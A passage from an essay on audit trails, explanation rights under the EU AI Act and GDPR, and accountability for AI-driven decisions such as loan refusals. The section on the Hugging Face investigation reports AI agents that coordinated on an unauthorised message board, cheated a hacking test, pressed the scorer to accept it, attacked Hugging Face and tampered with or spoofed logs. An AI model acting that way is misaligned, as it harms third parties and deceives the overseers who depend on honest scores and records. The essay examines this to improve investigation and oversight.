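These are reports about colleagues from people on a paid survey platform, most of them with no more than five years' experience. We cannot use them to estimate how often anyone falsifies records, and only one describes altered data. But the survey is good evidence that record-keeping affects the work it documents, for better and worse. A loan officer who must write a paragraph whenever she overrules the network might think harder about each case or stop overruling its decisions.

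An auditor can make some kinds of falsification harder. Daily Merkle roots of the records, held by an outsider, would expose mass changes made before an audit, but not reasons that were false from the start. To find false reasons, the auditor could pick 50 refusals at random and compare the stated reasons with emails, telephone records and the applicants' own accounts.

### What the law asks for

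The EU's AI Act puts some of these duties into law for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 11 requires technical documentation before a system goes on the market. Article 12 requires systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the resulting logs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

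A July 2026 regulation postponed many of the duties. According to Zhao and colleagues, the logging duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Articles 11 and 19 belong to the same part of the Act. Article 86 is in a different chapter but concerns the same high-risk uses, so a bank might argue that nobody can rely on it before December 2027.

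European applicants already have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU's Court of Justice clarified in February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

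| Rule | What it demands | Trace, explanation or justification |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 | Documentation of how the provider built and tested the system | A trace, and part of a justification, because the provider has to show that the system complies with the Act |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic recording of events | A trace |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Keeping those logs for at least six months | A trace |
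| AI Act, Article 86 | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision | An explanation |
| Case C-203/22 | The procedure and principles actually applied to a person's data | An explanation |

The rules on traces mostly serve authorities, while the rules on explanation serve applicants. Neither requires the bank to persuade Maria that 0.25 is a reasonable threshold. She could dispute the threshold if she challenged the refusal, but the explanation might not give her the evidence to do so. Daniel, whose problem is a false income figure, would benefit more from his separate right under the data protection rules to a copy of his data.

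Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 requires recording but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A loan agent's log could comply with Article 12 and still leave the supervisor unable to tell whether an employee had approved every refusal.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) uses OpenAI's internal records to reconstruct a serious incident in which agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. For the investigation, two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

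They established much about the sequence of events. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Within four hours, they had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheating. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that there were more than 70,000 messages, that 700 agents took part in the attack, and that their apparent motive was to learn how the scoring software worked.

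These findings required stored messages, which show who communicated with whom and in what order. Querying the models afterwards could not have produced them. The finding about motive is less certain than the counts because it relies on the agents' written reasoning. That reasoning is evidence of why they acted, but Young's experiments with hints showed that such text can leave out what influenced a model.

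Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs, and according to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. Investigators in that position need records that the agents could not write to, such as Hugging Face's own server logs, which are independent of both the agents' transcripts and OpenAI's records.

Messages can show what the agents did without showing what in their training led them to do it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks future investigators should establish whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedy would deal with the cause. METR also thinks they should ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Finding that out requires running the model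 again, because logs don't record circumstances that never occurred. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The investigation also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Redwood Research's web edition of the report (2026) gives the dates under examination as 26 June to 13 July, while Greenblatt notes that OpenAI defined the incident period as 7 to 13 July. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This statement is more credible from them than it would be from OpenAI, but readers still have to trust three people's judgment about text that nobody else can see. A commenter on the report at LessWrong, an online forum, calls OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and asks for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents.

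In Bovens's terms, METR and Redwood could question the actor and publish a judgment, but had no power to impose consequences. With six days of voluntary access, they produced a much more detailed account than outsiders could have assembled from public information. This arrangement is a weak precedent for companies with more to hide, because they can refuse access.

### Privacy, secrecy and cost

The records that help an auditor can harm the people in them. Maria's file contains her income, debts and refusal, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records may also attract police and surveillance agencies. In Chappidi and colleagues' survey, only 18% of participants considered the reuse of records a concern. An independent second log increases the risk because another organisation then holds the data, so Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting it to the fields needed to settle the claim. If the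 claim is that an employee approved each refusal letter, the mail server has to record the letter's hash, the recipient and the time, but not Maria's income.

Trade secrecy is a good reason to limit who sees the weights, but a poor reason to refuse an audit. The Court of Justice took a similar position in C-203/22, ruling that a company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. Auditors can also work on the company's premises, as METR's did, or accept a zero-knowledge proof where the claim concerns a calculation, though they can't learn from such a proof why the bank chose its threshold. Letting the supervisor but not Maria inspect the weights is a reasonable compromise. Withholding her own data and the bank's reasons from her is much less reasonable, because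 a competitor couldn't use either to copy the network.

Storage costs little for a model like version 7. Twenty inputs at eight bytes each take 160 bytes per applicant, or 160 megabytes for a million applicants. Agents that exchange tens of thousands of messages produce far more data, and somebody has to read enough of it to understand what happened. The larger expense at the bank would be the time people spend writing down reasons, answering auditors and comparing records with original documents. The bank could reduce that time by examining every refusal close to the threshold and a random sample of the rest.

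The bank should keep Maria's file at least until her time to bring a claim has run out. Deleting it after six months would protect her privacy, but she would lose the evidence if she discovered in the eighth month that the bank had treated her unfairly. While the bank keeps the file, it should limit access to staff who handle complaints and audits.
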